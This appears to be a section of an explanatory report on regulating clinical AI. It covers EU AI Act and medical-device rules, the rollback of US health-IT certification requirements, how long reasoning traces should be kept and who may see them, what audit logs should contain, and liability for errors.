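Under the EU AI Act, AI software that is itself a medical device is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body, called a notified body, to assess it. Device law generally requires this for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, explains in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that the AI Act's requirements apply directly to devices, alongside the device regulations. The developer follows the assessment procedure in device law, which will also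 cover the AI Act's requirements.

Software that assigns urgency scores in an emergency department could belong to both groups. The amended Act specifies which assessment procedure such a system follows, but its article on dates leaves unclear which date applies. A developer would be prudent to plan for the earlier date.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the underlying model could plausibly count as such a change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which may matter to public hospitals.

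The requirements could still change. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that it can limit the overlapping duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Article 26, which contains the hospital's duties, is not among them. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed making the device regulations the main framework for medical AI, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* describes, but the proposal is not law. Hospitals must already take measures to help their staff understand the AI systems they use.

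### Transparency in US health records

Separate US rules cover electronic health record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification program for them, and Medicare payments give hospitals a strong reason to use certified systems. From the end of 2024, the HTI-1 rule required certified systems to give users information about decision-support tools, called "source attributes". According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), these included the tool's developer, its release and revision dates, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data.

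ONC has dropped this requirement. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the HTI-5 final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes all source attributes and the risk-management requirements for predictive tools, effective 28 December 2026. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). ONC did keep the privacy and security criteria it had proposed to remove.

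Source attributes described a tool in general, not its reasoning about one patient, so they could not replace an audit. But they gave hospitals a standard way to learn when a developer had revised a tool and which uses it was not meant for. Hospitals will now have to ask for this information in their contracts. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises developers of predictive tools to check which obligations they still have under customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination laws.

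In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends continuing to monitor the quality of AI tools after deployment and reporting safety events.

### Storing traces

Whether a stored trace belongs to the medical record probably depends on how the hospital uses it. Under the US health privacy law, HIPAA, patients can generally see the records a hospital uses to make decisions about them. A trace that a clinician read before ordering apixaban probably qualifies, while one that only a quality team reads months later probably doesn't. Automated audits are harder to classify, because if software checks every trace and withholds advice when one fails, the hospital is arguably using even traces nobody opens to make decisions about patients. The hospital should settle its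 policy in advance, since it affects what patients can see and how long traces must be kept.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for clinical use, since a patient may complain about an injury years later. US hospitals that participate in Medicare must keep medical records for at least five years, and state laws often require longer. But European data protection law forbids organizations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the traces behind advice that reached a clinician for as long as the medical record, and to delete the rest sooner.

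A trace can reveal as much about a patient as the chart, so it needs the same protection. HIPAA allows staff to use patient data for treatment and for quality review, but quality reviewers should see only what they need. If an outside company runs the judge model, it also receives patient data, so the hospital needs a privacy agreement with that company.

None of the US rules above requires a hospital to record which model version produced a particular recommendation. It should do so anyway, and a product name may not be enough, since a provider can change the model behind it. A useful entry would contain:

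- the exact version of the model, its settings and the full prompt
- the chart entries it received, with their dates, and the version of any label or guideline
- the answer, and the trace or summary if there was one
- the version and result of each check, including checks that didn't finish
- what the clinician saw and did

For the apixaban patient, this entry would show that the 68 kg weight came from a March 2024 note and whether the software compared it with today's weight before the clinician saw the dose.

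### Who answers for an error the audit missed

None of the US rules above assigns responsibility for such an error. Malpractice is mostly a matter of state law, and a court may look at the conduct of the clinician, the hospital and the developer. The FDA exemption determines whether the agency regulates the software, not who pays for an injury. The federal health department asked for comments on liability for clinical AI in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark A Strategic Pivot In Federal Health IT Policy*, but that request did not change anyone's duties.

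The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a developer fails to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective, which gives developers a reason to keep good logs.

A hospital that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one also takes on a developer's duties, because the AI Act then treats it as the system's provider. The original provider must then share the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The amended Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The agreement need not include raw traces, so a hospital or developer that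 wants them has to negotiate for them.

Better records can also increase a hospital's legal exposure. If the log shows that the weight check failed and the software released the 5 mg recommendation anyway, the hospital will find it hard to argue that the clinician alone was at fault.
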